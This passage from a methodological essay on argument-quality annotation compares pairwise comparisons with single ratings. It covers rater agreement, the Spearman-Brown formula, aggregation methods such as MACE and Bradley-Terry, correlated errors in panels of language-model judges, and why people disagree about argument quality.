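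The same rule makes transitivity easier to achieve. If the scores of three arguments all differ by at least 0.2, the best and worst are at least 0.4 apart. A cycle then requires workers either to prefer the worst argument to the best, or to prefer the lower-scoring argument in both of the other pairs. But another rule probably lowered agreement. The two arguments in a pair could differ in length by at most 20%, so workers could not simply choose the longer one. Choosing the longer argument, which worked so well on Habernal and Gurevych's pairs, was right only 55% of the time on these.

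Toledo and colleagues also screened workers differently for the two tasks. They removed people from the single-argument task for failing test questions about which side an argument supported, for agreeing too little with others on that question, or for answering "yes" to at least 80% of the quality questions. In the pair task, they tested and removed people based on their quality judgments, and excluded anyone whose average kappa with other workers was below 0.15. If they had applied that rule to single arguments, the kappa of 0.10 would have risen to at least 0.15, because everyone below that level would have been removed. The test questions may also have trained the pair workers, who received an alert whenever they failed one and so learned which argument was supposed to be better.

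The wording of the questions probably also widened the gap. Workers asked what most people would prefer had more reason to set aside an unusual personal taste than workers asked for a recommendation. Workers could also answer "no" to the recommendation question because of typos, since the friend had to use the argument as it stands, and they may differ in how much typos bother them. In the pair task, workers preferred a badly misspelled argument about fossil fuels and acid rain to a cleanly written one about energy markets.

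Some workers say "yes" more readily than others, which also lowers the kappa for single arguments, even when the workers would rank the arguments identically. Comparisons avoid this problem, so this part of the gap reflects a real advantage over yes/no questions. The advantage may be smaller when compared with finer rating scales.

Other argument datasets do little to separate these causes. Gienapp and colleagues collected 41,859 comparisons for a statistical model that turns wins into scores. Only one worker judged each pair on each quality, so no agreement figure is available, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* points out.

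*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* offers a partial check on how the choice of pairs affects agreement. The researchers scored arguments using the same yes/no question as Toledo and colleagues, then had seven people from the same preselected group of workers compare pairs with different gaps in score. At least five of the seven chose the same argument in 85% of pairs with scores no more than 0.25 apart, and in 97% of pairs with scores more than 0.75 apart. Coin tosses would produce such a majority 45% of the time.

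If the winning argument got the same share of votes in every pair within a group, these results correspond to kappas of about 0.36 for the close pairs and 0.64 for the distant ones. This rough calculation suggests that agreement depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. Even on close pairs, though, workers seem to have agreed more than they did on single arguments, where their kappa was 0.12. The arguments in some close pairs may still have differed clearly in quality, because the scores are unreliable.

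### The two repeat tests

The correlations of 0.53 and 0.81 are even harder to compare than the kappas, because the panels differed in size and larger panels give more stable results. For single arguments, Toledo and colleagues split the existing ratings into two groups, so each score was based on as few as seven workers. For pairs, they repeated the whole task, with about 16 workers per pair the first time and presumably a similar number the second.

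The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates the size of this effect. If two panels correlate at r, panels k times as large should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 7 workers to 16 makes k about 2.3, which raises the correlation for single arguments from 0.53 to about 0.72. So more than half of the gap disappears when the panels are the same size.

The choice of pairs could account for the rest. Toledo and colleagues drew the 500 repeated pairs from a set in which at least 70% of workers had already agreed on the winner, which left out the close contests, whose results are the most likely to change. The delay may have lowered the result for the pairs, since workers' standards or the mix of workers may have changed over the months. By the same formula, a kappa of 0.42 between individuals implies a correlation of about 0.92 between panels of 16,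 which is higher than the observed 0.81. Still, the two tests don't show that comparisons are more repeatable than single ratings.

### Experiments with fairer comparisons

Scores contain more information than comparisons, and people can turn scores into comparisons by checking which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether asking for comparisons directly can still produce better data. In seven experiments with 100 people each, the researchers randomly assigned each person to score items or compare them, then converted the scores into comparisons.

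Direct comparisons were more accurate than those derived from estimates on all five tasks with a correct answer, sometimes by a wide margin. When people judged distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of derived ones. People apparently don't compare two things by first scoring each one. The gains were smaller on the two tasks without a correct answer, which are closer to judging arguments. For advertising taglines, 29% of direct comparisons conflicted with each other, against 31% of derived ones. For the relevance of search results, the figures were 22% and 27%. Comparing was also faster in every experiment.

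A more recent experiment on paintings shows that raw agreement figures can mislead. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and then compared pairs of them, with five experts judging each category of painting. All five made the same choice on 42.4% of the pairs but gave the same score to only 5.7% of the paintings. Much of that difference arises because a comparison had three possible answers and a rating had five.

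Zhao and colleagues then converted each expert's scores into wins and ties on the same pairs. This raised unanimous agreement on the ratings from 5.7% to 28.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters, was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. Direct comparison still produced more agreement, but by a much smaller margin than in Toledo and colleagues' study. The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours, compared with 7 for the ratings, because each painting appeared in many pairs.

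This experiment was not perfectly balanced either, because the experts always rated the paintings first and so already knew them when they made the comparisons. But while rating, they could look at reference paintings for each score, which should have reduced differences in how they used the scale. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found more agreement on comparisons than on direct ratings when people judged how well captions matched images, though they had only eight participants.

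Research on exam essays gives the most reason to doubt that comparing itself improves judgments. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 English essays that different groups of examiners had marked or compared. They recreated each comparison from the marks, treating the essay with the higher mark as the winner. The resulting scores predicted students' other English results about as well as scores from real comparisons. They conclude that the benefit of comparative judgement comes mainly from collecting many judgments per essay and adjusting for severe or lenient examiners. Comparing a pair took 3.5 minutes, less than the estimated 7 minutes for marking one essay.

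Their study also shows that the choice of pairs can inflate reliability. Random pairs gave a reported reliability of 0.72. An adaptive method of choosing pairs gave 0.97, but its scores predicted other results slightly less well.

These experiments suggest that comparisons have a real advantage over yes/no ratings, but probably only a modest one over ratings on a finer scale, corrected for how severe each rater is. The difference between 0.10 and 0.42 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of comparison itself.

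A fair experiment would randomly assign people from one pool to either rate or compare the same arguments. Both groups would have the same training, screening and definition of quality. One group would rate the arguments on a scale with several levels, and the other would compare random pairs. The researchers would then convert each person's ratings into wins and ties and calculate the same coefficient for both methods. Any repeat test would use equally large panels and the same delay for both. The researchers would also need to report the time spent, since comparing every pair takes far more judgments than rating every argument once.

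### Whether ratings and comparisons pick the same winners

Higher agreement on comparisons would be of limited use to someone who wanted absolute ratings if the two methods measured different things. In their follow-up paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues compared the crowd's preferences on 736 pairs with the average ratings of the three Dagstuhl experts. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.64 for overall quality, the highest of the fifteen dimensions. It was 0.63 for reasonableness, 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness, and only 0.38 for emotional appeal. A tau of 0.64 means that, excluding ties in the experts' ratings, the experts rated the crowd's winner higher overall at least 82% of the time.

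This is a good match, considering that different people used different methods, but it may partly reflect a shared preference for longer posts, since length alone predicted the crowd's choice almost as well in the larger dataset. The sample was also fairly easy to judge, because the researchers picked posts from different levels of the crowd's ranking and every pair had a winner.

Length is a less likely explanation for the 75% match in Toledo and colleagues' data, because they paired arguments of similar length. But the match may still be inflated, because in the first rounds they based the test questions for workers judging pairs on the scores given to individual arguments. Workers who disagreed with those scores were therefore more likely to fail and be removed.

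Ratings and comparisons may differ more when the task is more subjective. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reports a test of six crowdsourcing experiments. The evidence that direct comparisons differed from scores converted into comparisons was stronger for taglines, search results and ages guessed from photographs than for the other tasks. This evidence consists of p-values, which also depend on the number of responses, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

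People's choices between two arguments match the arguments' individual scores more often when the scores are further apart. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, most raters preferred the higher-scoring argument in 66% of pairs with scores within 0.25 of each other, 74% of those up to 0.5 apart, 90% of those up to 0.75 apart and all of those further apart. These figures leave out pairs without a clear majority, and fewer than 1% of all possible pairs had scores more than 0.75 apart. Toledo and colleagues suggest rating every argument singly first, then using the more expensive comparisons only for pairs with similar scores. That seems sensible, although people tend to agree less on those pairs, so each one may need more raters.

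## Turning many weak judgments into one score

An average can be useful even when the raters barely agree. Suppose 67% of a large crowd would call argument A convincing, and 33% would say the same of argument B. In a batch with equal numbers of arguments like A and B, two raters from this crowd would reach a kappa of only 0.12. If one rater votes on each argument, A wins 45% of the time, loses 11% of the time, and ties otherwise. With ten votes on each argument, A wins 91% of the time and loses less than 4% of the time. Averaging more votes partly cancels out the raters' individual quirks but preserves the crowd's overall preference for A.

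### How reliability grows with the panel

The Spearman-Brown formula, which helped above to compare panels of different sizes, gives the size of this effect. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the correlation one would expect between two raters' scores, the reliability of the average of n raters is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from treating each score as the sum of a part that all raters share, with variance T, and an individual error, with variance E. The reliability of one rater is T / (T + E). Averaging the scores of n raters leaves T unchanged but divides the error variance by n, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/n), which is the same formula in terms of T and E.

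The derivation assumes that the raters' errors are independent and about equally large, and that any added raters resemble the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* illustrates when the last assumption makes sense. A researcher who has trained two students to judge how aggressive children are can ask what more raters would add, because the researcher could train more students. The question is pointless if the raters are a child's parents, since there are no more parents to add.

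Raters can produce a reliable combined score without sharing the same idea of quality. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that when test questions are drawn at random from a pool, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula predicts as questions are added, even if the pool measures several abilities. The same reasoning should apply to raters drawn at random from a crowd.

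*Better Together* examined how reliably people apply US standards for intelligence reports. The intraclass correlation was 0.498 for the average of two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for fifteen. From the two-rater figure, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen. These results illustrate the formula but barely test it, because the intraclass correlation for averages is based on the same reasoning.

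### Ten votes on each of 30,497 arguments

Comparing two separate panels is a better test. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Shai Gretz and colleagues at IBM collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. Ten crowd workers voted yes or no on each argument, and their average kappa was 0.12, as mentioned earlier. The researchers then split each argument's ten votes at random into two groups of five and scored the argument from each group. The two scores correlated at 0.42 across arguments.

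Running the formula backwards from 0.42 gives the reliability of one rater:

0.42 / (5 − 4 × 0.42) ≈ 0.13

Running it forwards gives the reliability of all ten:

(2 × 0.42) / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 0.59

Gretz and colleagues do not report these two figures, which are calculated from their published correlation. The figures are approximate, partly because the scores were weighted averages, not simple ones. The rank correlation between the weighted averages was lower, at 0.36, which would imply about 0.10 for one rater and 0.53 for ten. Still, the estimate of 0.13 is close to the kappa of 0.12, which the researchers calculated differently, so the formula seems to describe this crowd well.

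| Raters per argument | Predicted reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 28 | 0.80 |
| 63 | 0.90 |

A reliability of 0.59 means that scores from ten other workers would correlate with these at about 0.59. That is good enough to separate the best fifth of the arguments from the worst fifth, but not to choose between two arguments with similar scores. The prediction applies only to workers like these, whom IBM drew from a group of 600 who had agreed well with others on earlier tasks. Panels drawn from an unselected crowd would probably have to be larger to be as reliable.

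The same calculation helps show whether ten crowd ratings give stable results in the Dagstuhl corpus, which had been unclear. Individual workers agreed at alphas of 0.10 to 0.14 on the main dimensions and overall quality, which implies a reliability of about 0.53 to 0.62 for the average of ten ratings. Ten ratings are clearly more reliable than five, but another ten workers could still produce a noticeably different ranking.

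The IBM scores seem to reflect qualities that experienced raters recognize. The researchers sorted the arguments into five equal groups by score and sampled 100 across the groups. Three annotators who did not know the groups then rated them from 1 to 3 on ten of the taxonomy's dimensions. On every dimension, the average rating was highest for the top group, lower for the middle groups and lowest for the bottom group. The gap between top and bottom was largest for global relevance (0.72 points) and effectiveness (0.64). The scores correlated only weakly with length (about 0.2), although the 210-character limit gave length little chance to affect them.

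Ng and colleagues misreport the kappa of 0.12 in a later paper. They write that Toledo and colleagues at IBM showed workers pairs of arguments, and they cite the figure as a sign that simplifying the task this far does not improve agreement. But the 0.12 comes from yes/no votes on single arguments. When the IBM researchers did ask workers to compare pairs, kappa was 0.42. The 0.12 is therefore not evidence against comparisons, though it may be evidence against the yes/no question.

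### Giving some raters more weight

A simple average counts every vote equally. Gretz and colleagues also tried a weighted average, which weights each vote by the worker's reliability, measured as their average kappa with other workers. The score is the total weight of the "yes" voters divided by the total weight of all voters.

MACE, the method that Wachsmuth and colleagues used on their crowd ratings, estimates both the correct labels and how reliable each rater is. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models each rater as either giving the correct label for an item or "spamming", which means picking a label out of habit without regard to the item. Because neither the correct labels nor the spamming rates are known in advance, the program starts from a random guess, uses it to estimate the labels, uses the labels to estimate each rater's reliability,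 and repeats. It does this from 100 different starting points and keeps the result that best fits the data.

Suppose two raters say "yes" to an argument and a third says "no". The first two copy the correct label 20% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, while the third copies it 80% of the time. Each of the first two would say "yes" with probability 0.6 if the correct label were "yes" and 0.4 if it were "no", so each of their votes favours "yes" by 1.5 to 1. By the same reasoning, the third vote favours "no" by 9 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 1 to 4 that "yes" is correct, or a 20% chance. A simple average of the votes would be 0.67, and an average weighted by the same reliabilities would be 0.33.

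MACE multiplies the evidence from each rater, so its scores tend toward 0 or 1. If ten raters each copy the correct label 30% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, a vote of seven to three gives a MACE score of 0.92 and an average of 0.70. Most MACE scores in the IBM data were therefore close to 0 or 1. The weighted averages were most common near 1, because workers said "yes" more often than "no", and became steadily rarer toward 0.

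MACE has done well on tasks with correct answers. Hovy and colleagues found that it labeled 93% of items correctly when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for a majority vote. The figures were 94% and 93% for the order of events, and both methods reached 99% for the meanings of ambiguous words. Reliability estimates from the better of two versions of MACE correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.13 to 0.80 for average kappa, the measure IBM used for its weights.

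Arguments have no known correct quality scores, so the IBM researchers checked their scores against pairwise comparisons. They took pairs that two scoring methods ranked differently and asked seven workers which argument was better. Among pairs with a clear majority, workers favored the weighted average over the simple average 59% of the time, MACE over the simple average 61% of the time, and MACE over the weighted average 55% of the time. MACE and the weighted average disagreed on only about a fifth of all pairs, so MACE's overall advantage was about two percentage points.

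The earlier figures on how often the higher-scoring argument wins were for the weighted average. The researchers ran the same check on MACE.

| Gap between the two scores | Weighted average | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 66% | 64% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% | 81% |
| Over 0.75 | 100% | 88% |
| Share of all pairs with a gap over 0.75 | Under 1% | 19.5% |

The weighted average hardly ever produces a gap as large as those in the fourth row, where it looks better, while MACE does so for almost a fifth of pairs. A large gap between MACE scores means that one argument very probably deserves a "yes" and the other a "no", which doesn't show that one is much better. Gretz and colleagues lean toward the weighted average for this reason, which seems right for ranking arguments, though their tests found no clear winner.

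Both methods can wrongly classify people with unusual taste as careless. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that people who try always find the correct label, is unrealistic even for ordinary labeling tasks. The assumption is even harder to defend when the question is whether an argument is persuasive.

### Scores from comparisons

Pairwise comparisons produce winners, and turning these into scores takes a different method. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each argument a positive score p, and the probability that argument i beats argument j is

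p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An argument with a score of 4 should therefore win two-thirds of its comparisons with an argument that has a score of 2. Only the ratios between scores matter, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged (*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, 2022). Researchers often use the logarithms of the scores, which turn equal ratios into equal distances.

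Suppose 15 raters compare each pair of three arguments, and the votes are 11 to 4 every time.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes predicted by scores of 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11 to 4 | 10 to 5 |
| B against C | 11 to 4 | 10 to 5 |
| A against C | 11 to 4 | 12 to 3 |

The best scores make the observed votes most probable, which means they maximize the product of the probabilities of all 45 votes. Setting the derivative of the product's logarithm to zero shows that each argument's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. A won 22 votes, B won 15 and C won 8. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, since they predict 10 + 12 = 22 wins for A, 5 + 10 = 15 for B and 5 + 3 = 8 for C. With more arguments, a computer finds the scores by starting with equal scores and adjusting them until the predicted and actual wins match.

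The predictions for individual pairs are slightly off because the model assumes that advantages multiply. If A is favoured over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 2 to 1, then A must be favoured over C by 4 to 1. This assumption lets the model predict the result for a pair that nobody has judged, but it fails when people compare different pairs on different grounds. If A beat B on logic, B beat C on style and C beat A on relevance, each by 11 to 4, all three would get the same score, and the model would predict an even split for every pair.

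Ties need an extra rule. The simplest is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) does. Gienapp and colleagues instead use an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, in which raters call a tie when they cannot tell two arguments apart. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, write it as

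P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + θp_j)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) p_i p_j / ((p_i + θp_j)(θp_i + p_j))

A larger θ means more ties, and θ = 1 means none. If θ is 1.5, two equally good arguments tie 20% of the time, and each wins 40%. An argument with a score of 4 beats one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time, loses 14% and ties 13%. A tie is therefore evidence that two arguments are close in quality, and researchers would lose that evidence if they discarded tied votes.

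If an argument wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit to the data, so no finite score is best. Gienapp and colleagues keep all the scores finite by adding an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against every real one.

The imaginary argument does not measure absolute quality, however. It wins once and loses once against every other argument, so its score will land near the middle of any batch. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that most of their texts are mediocre because most of the scores cluster around that score, but a collection of excellent arguments would produce the same pattern. The published scores don't measure absolute quality either, because Webis (2020), the research group that distributes the data, lists them as standardized, which sets their average to zero.

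### Judging only some of the pairs

Bradley-Terry scores do not require a judgment on every pair, so researchers can save money by choosing pairs well. Gienapp and colleagues randomly divide the arguments on a topic into equal groups and arrange the groups in a ring. Workers compare each argument with all others in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups. With 32 arguments in eight groups of four, each argument is compared with 3 from its own group and 8 from the neighbouring groups, so workers judge 176 of the 496 possible pairs. Every argument gets the same number of comparisons, and the comparisons between neighbouring groups connect all the arguments, directly or indirectly.

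The researchers tested this design on 20 topics from Habernal and Gurevych's data, using 32 arguments from each. Five workers had judged every pair, giving 2,480 judgments per topic. The researchers calculated scores from all of these judgments and then from smaller samples.

| Judgments per topic | Share of the 2,480 judgments | Share of the 496 pairs | Correlation with the full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
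| 2,480 (every pair five times) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 496 (every pair once) | 20% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 368 | 15% | 74% | 0.92 |
| 176 | 7% | 35% | 0.82 |
| 80 | 3% | 16% | 0.66 |

The largest reported saving, 93%, corresponds to the row with 176 judgments. The baseline is five judgments on every pair, and most of the saving comes from asking one worker instead of five, which alone saves 80% and still gives a correlation of 0.95. Compared with judging every pair once, the ring design saves 65%, and the correlation falls to 0.82. The correlations are also slightly inflated because the full set of judgments includes the sampled ones.

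Gienapp and colleagues then used the design to build a new corpus, Webis-ArgQuality-20. They retrieved 1,610 texts on 20 topics from debate portals, and crowd workers rejected 339 of them as not being arguments. Workers compared pairs of the other 1,271 in three separate rounds, choosing the text with the better logical structure, the better style of speech or the greater usefulness in a debate. This took 41,859 judgments. In each round, workers judged an average of 698 of a topic's 2,043 pairs, once each. That is 34% of the pairs but only 7% of the judgments needed to cover every pair five times, so the 93% saving reported for the corpus again comes partly from judging each pair once instead of five times.

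The choice between judging more pairs and repeating the same ones matters less than the researchers suggest. In their test, 368 pairs judged once gave a correlation of 0.92, and 176 pairs judged twice gave 0.91. They list both as 368 judgments, but the second design needs only 352. Repeated judgments also let researchers measure agreement, which they can't do with the new corpus.

Even with the ring design, comparisons cost about $269 per question, while the researchers estimate that five ratings of each argument on a graded scale would have cost about $150. They argue that the more detailed scores are worth the extra money. They may be right, but they didn't collect ratings of the same arguments, so we can't tell from the corpus how much better the scores are.

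### Errors that raters share

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, a study of hiring in schools, gives a formula for the variance of an average rating. Adding raters shrinks the part due to individual raters and random error, but not the part due to what the raters have in common. That includes any shared bias, such as a preference for long arguments, which counts as reliable measurement in the Spearman-Brown formula.

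Suppose real quality and a shared bias each contribute a variance of 1 to the raters' scores, individual error contributes 8, and the three are unrelated.

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

With more raters, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with real quality can never exceed 0.71. Two panels of a hundred raters would produce almost the same combined scores, even though half the variation in those scores would come from bias.

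Something like this may affect Webis-ArgQuality-20, where scores correlate with length at 0.63 to 0.65. Gienapp and colleagues think much of this correlation is legitimate, because very short texts often give no proper reasons. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlation falls to between 0.28 and 0.37. This only partly supports their view, because a narrower range of lengths would lower the correlation anyway. Collecting more comparisons from the same crowd would not show how much of the correlation is legitimate.

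Weighting raters doesn't correct a bias that most of them share, and could make it worse. Raters who share a bias agree with each other, so MACE and kappa weighting both count them as reliable. If most of a crowd favours long arguments, the few who ignore length will look careless, and their votes will count for less.

Panels of language models show how much shared errors can matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another: whether it follows, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent raters that a panel is worth can be estimated as

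n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the raters' errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli predicted for independent models with the same accuracy. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

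More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method, an older relative of MACE, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on this task. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent models.

Kohli also estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the models. This comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most people chose. An error most people share would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The estimate also treats the human labels as interchangeable, so it doesn't show whether some groups of people make the same mistakes.

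More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent raters. A mixed panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). A panel with more independent errors is therefore not always more accurate.

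Shared errors can also make a difference between two sets of responses look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues collected ten votes on each pair of responses by prompting five models in two ways, then tested samples of 100 pairs to see whether one set was significantly better. In up to 28% of their samples, the difference was significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent but not when they treated each pair as one observation. The same applies to human votes on arguments, since ten votes on one argument are evidence about only that argument.

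## Why people disagree about argument quality

Two people may give the same argument different scores because one of them wasn't paying attention, they understood the question differently, they want different things from an argument, or they disagree about the topic. Researchers can screen out careless raters and rewrite unclear definitions, but differences in standards or beliefs will remain however carefully people work. All four causes lower an agreement coefficient, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

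| Cause | If the same person rates the argument again | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The score often changes | The person also fails simple checks, such as saying which side the argument supports |
| Unclear definitions | The score may change | People explain the question differently, and a clearer definition raises agreement |
| Different standards | The score mostly stays the same | The same people disagree in the same way on other topics |
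| Different beliefs | The score mostly stays the same | The disagreement reverses when the argument supports the other side |

Someone who dislikes emotional language will mark it down in arguments both for and against gun control, while someone who favours gun control will mark down mainly the arguments against it. To measure all four causes of disagreement at once, researchers would need to know each rater's views and have each rater score arguments for both sides at least twice.

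### Carelessness and unclear definitions

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) hid three checks in the arguments they gave to crowd workers. One was an instruction to choose the answer whose first number equals three minus two. They discarded the answers of the 38% of workers who failed at least two checks.

Raters who passed the checks for carelessness still disagreed often. In every dataset, all five raters of a pair of arguments agreed on at most 16% of pairs, although random answers would produce unanimity only about 1% of the time. Carelessness, though common, is therefore probably not the main cause of disagreement. However, people can pass these checks and still judge in haste.

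Careful raters can disagree when definitions are unclear. Suppose that, in a debate about closing zoos, someone writes that zoos should lower their prices because many families can't afford tickets. The argument has local relevance because the premise supports the conclusion, but it has hardly any global relevance because it does little to settle whether zoos should close. Raters who don't distinguish between the two could reasonably score its relevance as 1 or 3.

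Crowd workers' complaints that an argument was off topic matched the Dagstuhl experts' ratings of both local and global relevance, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95 for each. Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions are hard to separate. But an off-topic argument should score badly on both, so this result alone doesn't show that anyone confused them.

Two other complaints provide better evidence. Complaints about irrelevant reasons should correspond to low local relevance, but they matched global relevance more closely (0.71 against 0.45, on 16 pairs). Complaints about insufficient reasoning also matched global sufficiency more closely than local (0.85 against 0.74, on 11 pairs). The samples are tiny, and Wachsmuth and colleagues warn that their method inflates the values for rare complaints. Still, people don't seem to distinguish local from global quality the way the taxonomy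 does.

Wachsmuth and colleagues call for simpler dimensions or stricter guidelines. Stricter guidelines may be the better choice, since simpler definitions have done little to make individual raters agree.

### Different standards

The three Dagstuhl experts had helped write the definitions, but their scores still followed different patterns. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained a program to predict each expert's scores from text features such as length, spelling and pronouns. They trained it on 15 of the 16 issues and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every issue. The program predicted the third expert's scores particularly well, but for the second expert it was significantly better than a constant guess on hardly any dimensions.

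The second expert also differed most from the majority score on appropriateness, by an average of 0.46 points on the scale from 1 to 3, compared with 0.30 and 0.26 for the other experts and 0.28 for the program. The experts differ from each other more than these figures show, because each expert's own score counts towards the majority.

This looks like a difference in standards, but it could also be inconsistency. A program given mostly surface features can't distinguish an erratic rater from one who responds to the content. Wachsmuth and Werner say that the more predictable experts may be more reliable or just more influenced by the surface of the text. Asking the experts to rate the posts again would help separate the two explanations, because an erratic rater would often give different scores the second time.

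The experts seem to largely share a preference for length. Using only features related to length, the program predicted their average score for overall quality with a mean error of 0.36 points, about the same as with all the features (0.37) and lower than always guessing the average (0.45). A shared preference raises agreement, so it probably explains little of the disagreement unless some raters value length much more than others. Limiting arguments to 36 words, as Toledo and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but Wachsmuth and Werner point out that it also prevents deeper reasoning.

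Emotion might divide people more, because some readers think it strengthens an argument and others distrust it. Chen and Eger took 250 pairs of arguments in English or German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, but only one was emotional. They used the language model GPT-4o to tone down the emotional argument and add emotion to the other, while trying to keep the content the same. Crowd workers who checked a sample rated the similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5.

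Five people judged each original pair and three altered versions of it. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because the difference in emotion would have been obvious and they might have answered based on whether they thought emotion should count.

Emotion left people's judgments of arguments unchanged in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the other cases, its effect varied with the kind of text. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus, it helped and hurt about equally often (18% each). In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health and law, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%, perhaps because those subjects call for factual evidence.

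The even split in the Dagstuhl arguments could mean that some people like emotion and others don't, or it could be chance, since people sometimes change their answer even when nothing else has changed. The scoring could also make random changes look like an effect. If someone first preferred the emotional argument, any later change counted as a sign that emotion helps. If they first preferred the other argument, any change counted as a sign that emotion hurts. Random changes would therefore seem to favour emotion wherever the emotional arguments were more popular to begin with. Having people judge some unaltered pairs twice would show how much of the change is random.

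### Beliefs about the topic

The effect of beliefs has stronger experimental support. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, on a scale from 0 to 100. The arguments came from interest groups and political parties. Taber and Lodge edited them to have similar length and complexity, and the two sides received similar average ratings. They told the students that they would have to explain the controversy to other students, and instructed them to set their feelings aside.

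The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge put both the students' attitudes and the balance of their ratings (the pro arguments' total minus the con arguments' total) on scales from 0 to 1. The balance was 0.33 to 0.47 higher at the strongest possible support than at the strongest possible opposition, depending on the issue and the experiment. Among the third of students who knew most about politics, the difference was 0.48 to 0.67. Among the third who knew least and the third with the weakest attitudes, it was statistically significant in only one of four tests in each case, but these groups had only 17 to 24 students each.

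Carelessness can't easily explain this pattern, because students with strong attitudes or a lot of political knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with than on those they agreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts. The students wrote more about the opposing arguments, and nearly all of it was critical. They seem to have examined the other side's arguments closely and accepted their own side's with little scrutiny.

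Later experiments compared the effects of beliefs and argument quality on people's ratings. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans say how far they believed eight political claims and then rate one 75-word argument about each. Each argument either gave consistent evidence, included evidence against its own conclusion, or relied on a well-known supporter. People rated the consistent arguments highest and the appeals to authority lowest, but they also gave higher ratings to arguments that matched their beliefs.

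*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which 112 people rated arguments from 1 to 6. Ratings rose by 0.20 points for each step on a seven-point scale of belief, or 1.2 points from one end to the other. Good arguments scored only 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones.

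The researchers conclude that beliefs affect ratings more than quality does, but they compare the whole range of belief with a single kind of flaw. That flaw affected ratings as much as a 3.4-step difference in belief, and a worse flaw would presumably have had a larger effect.

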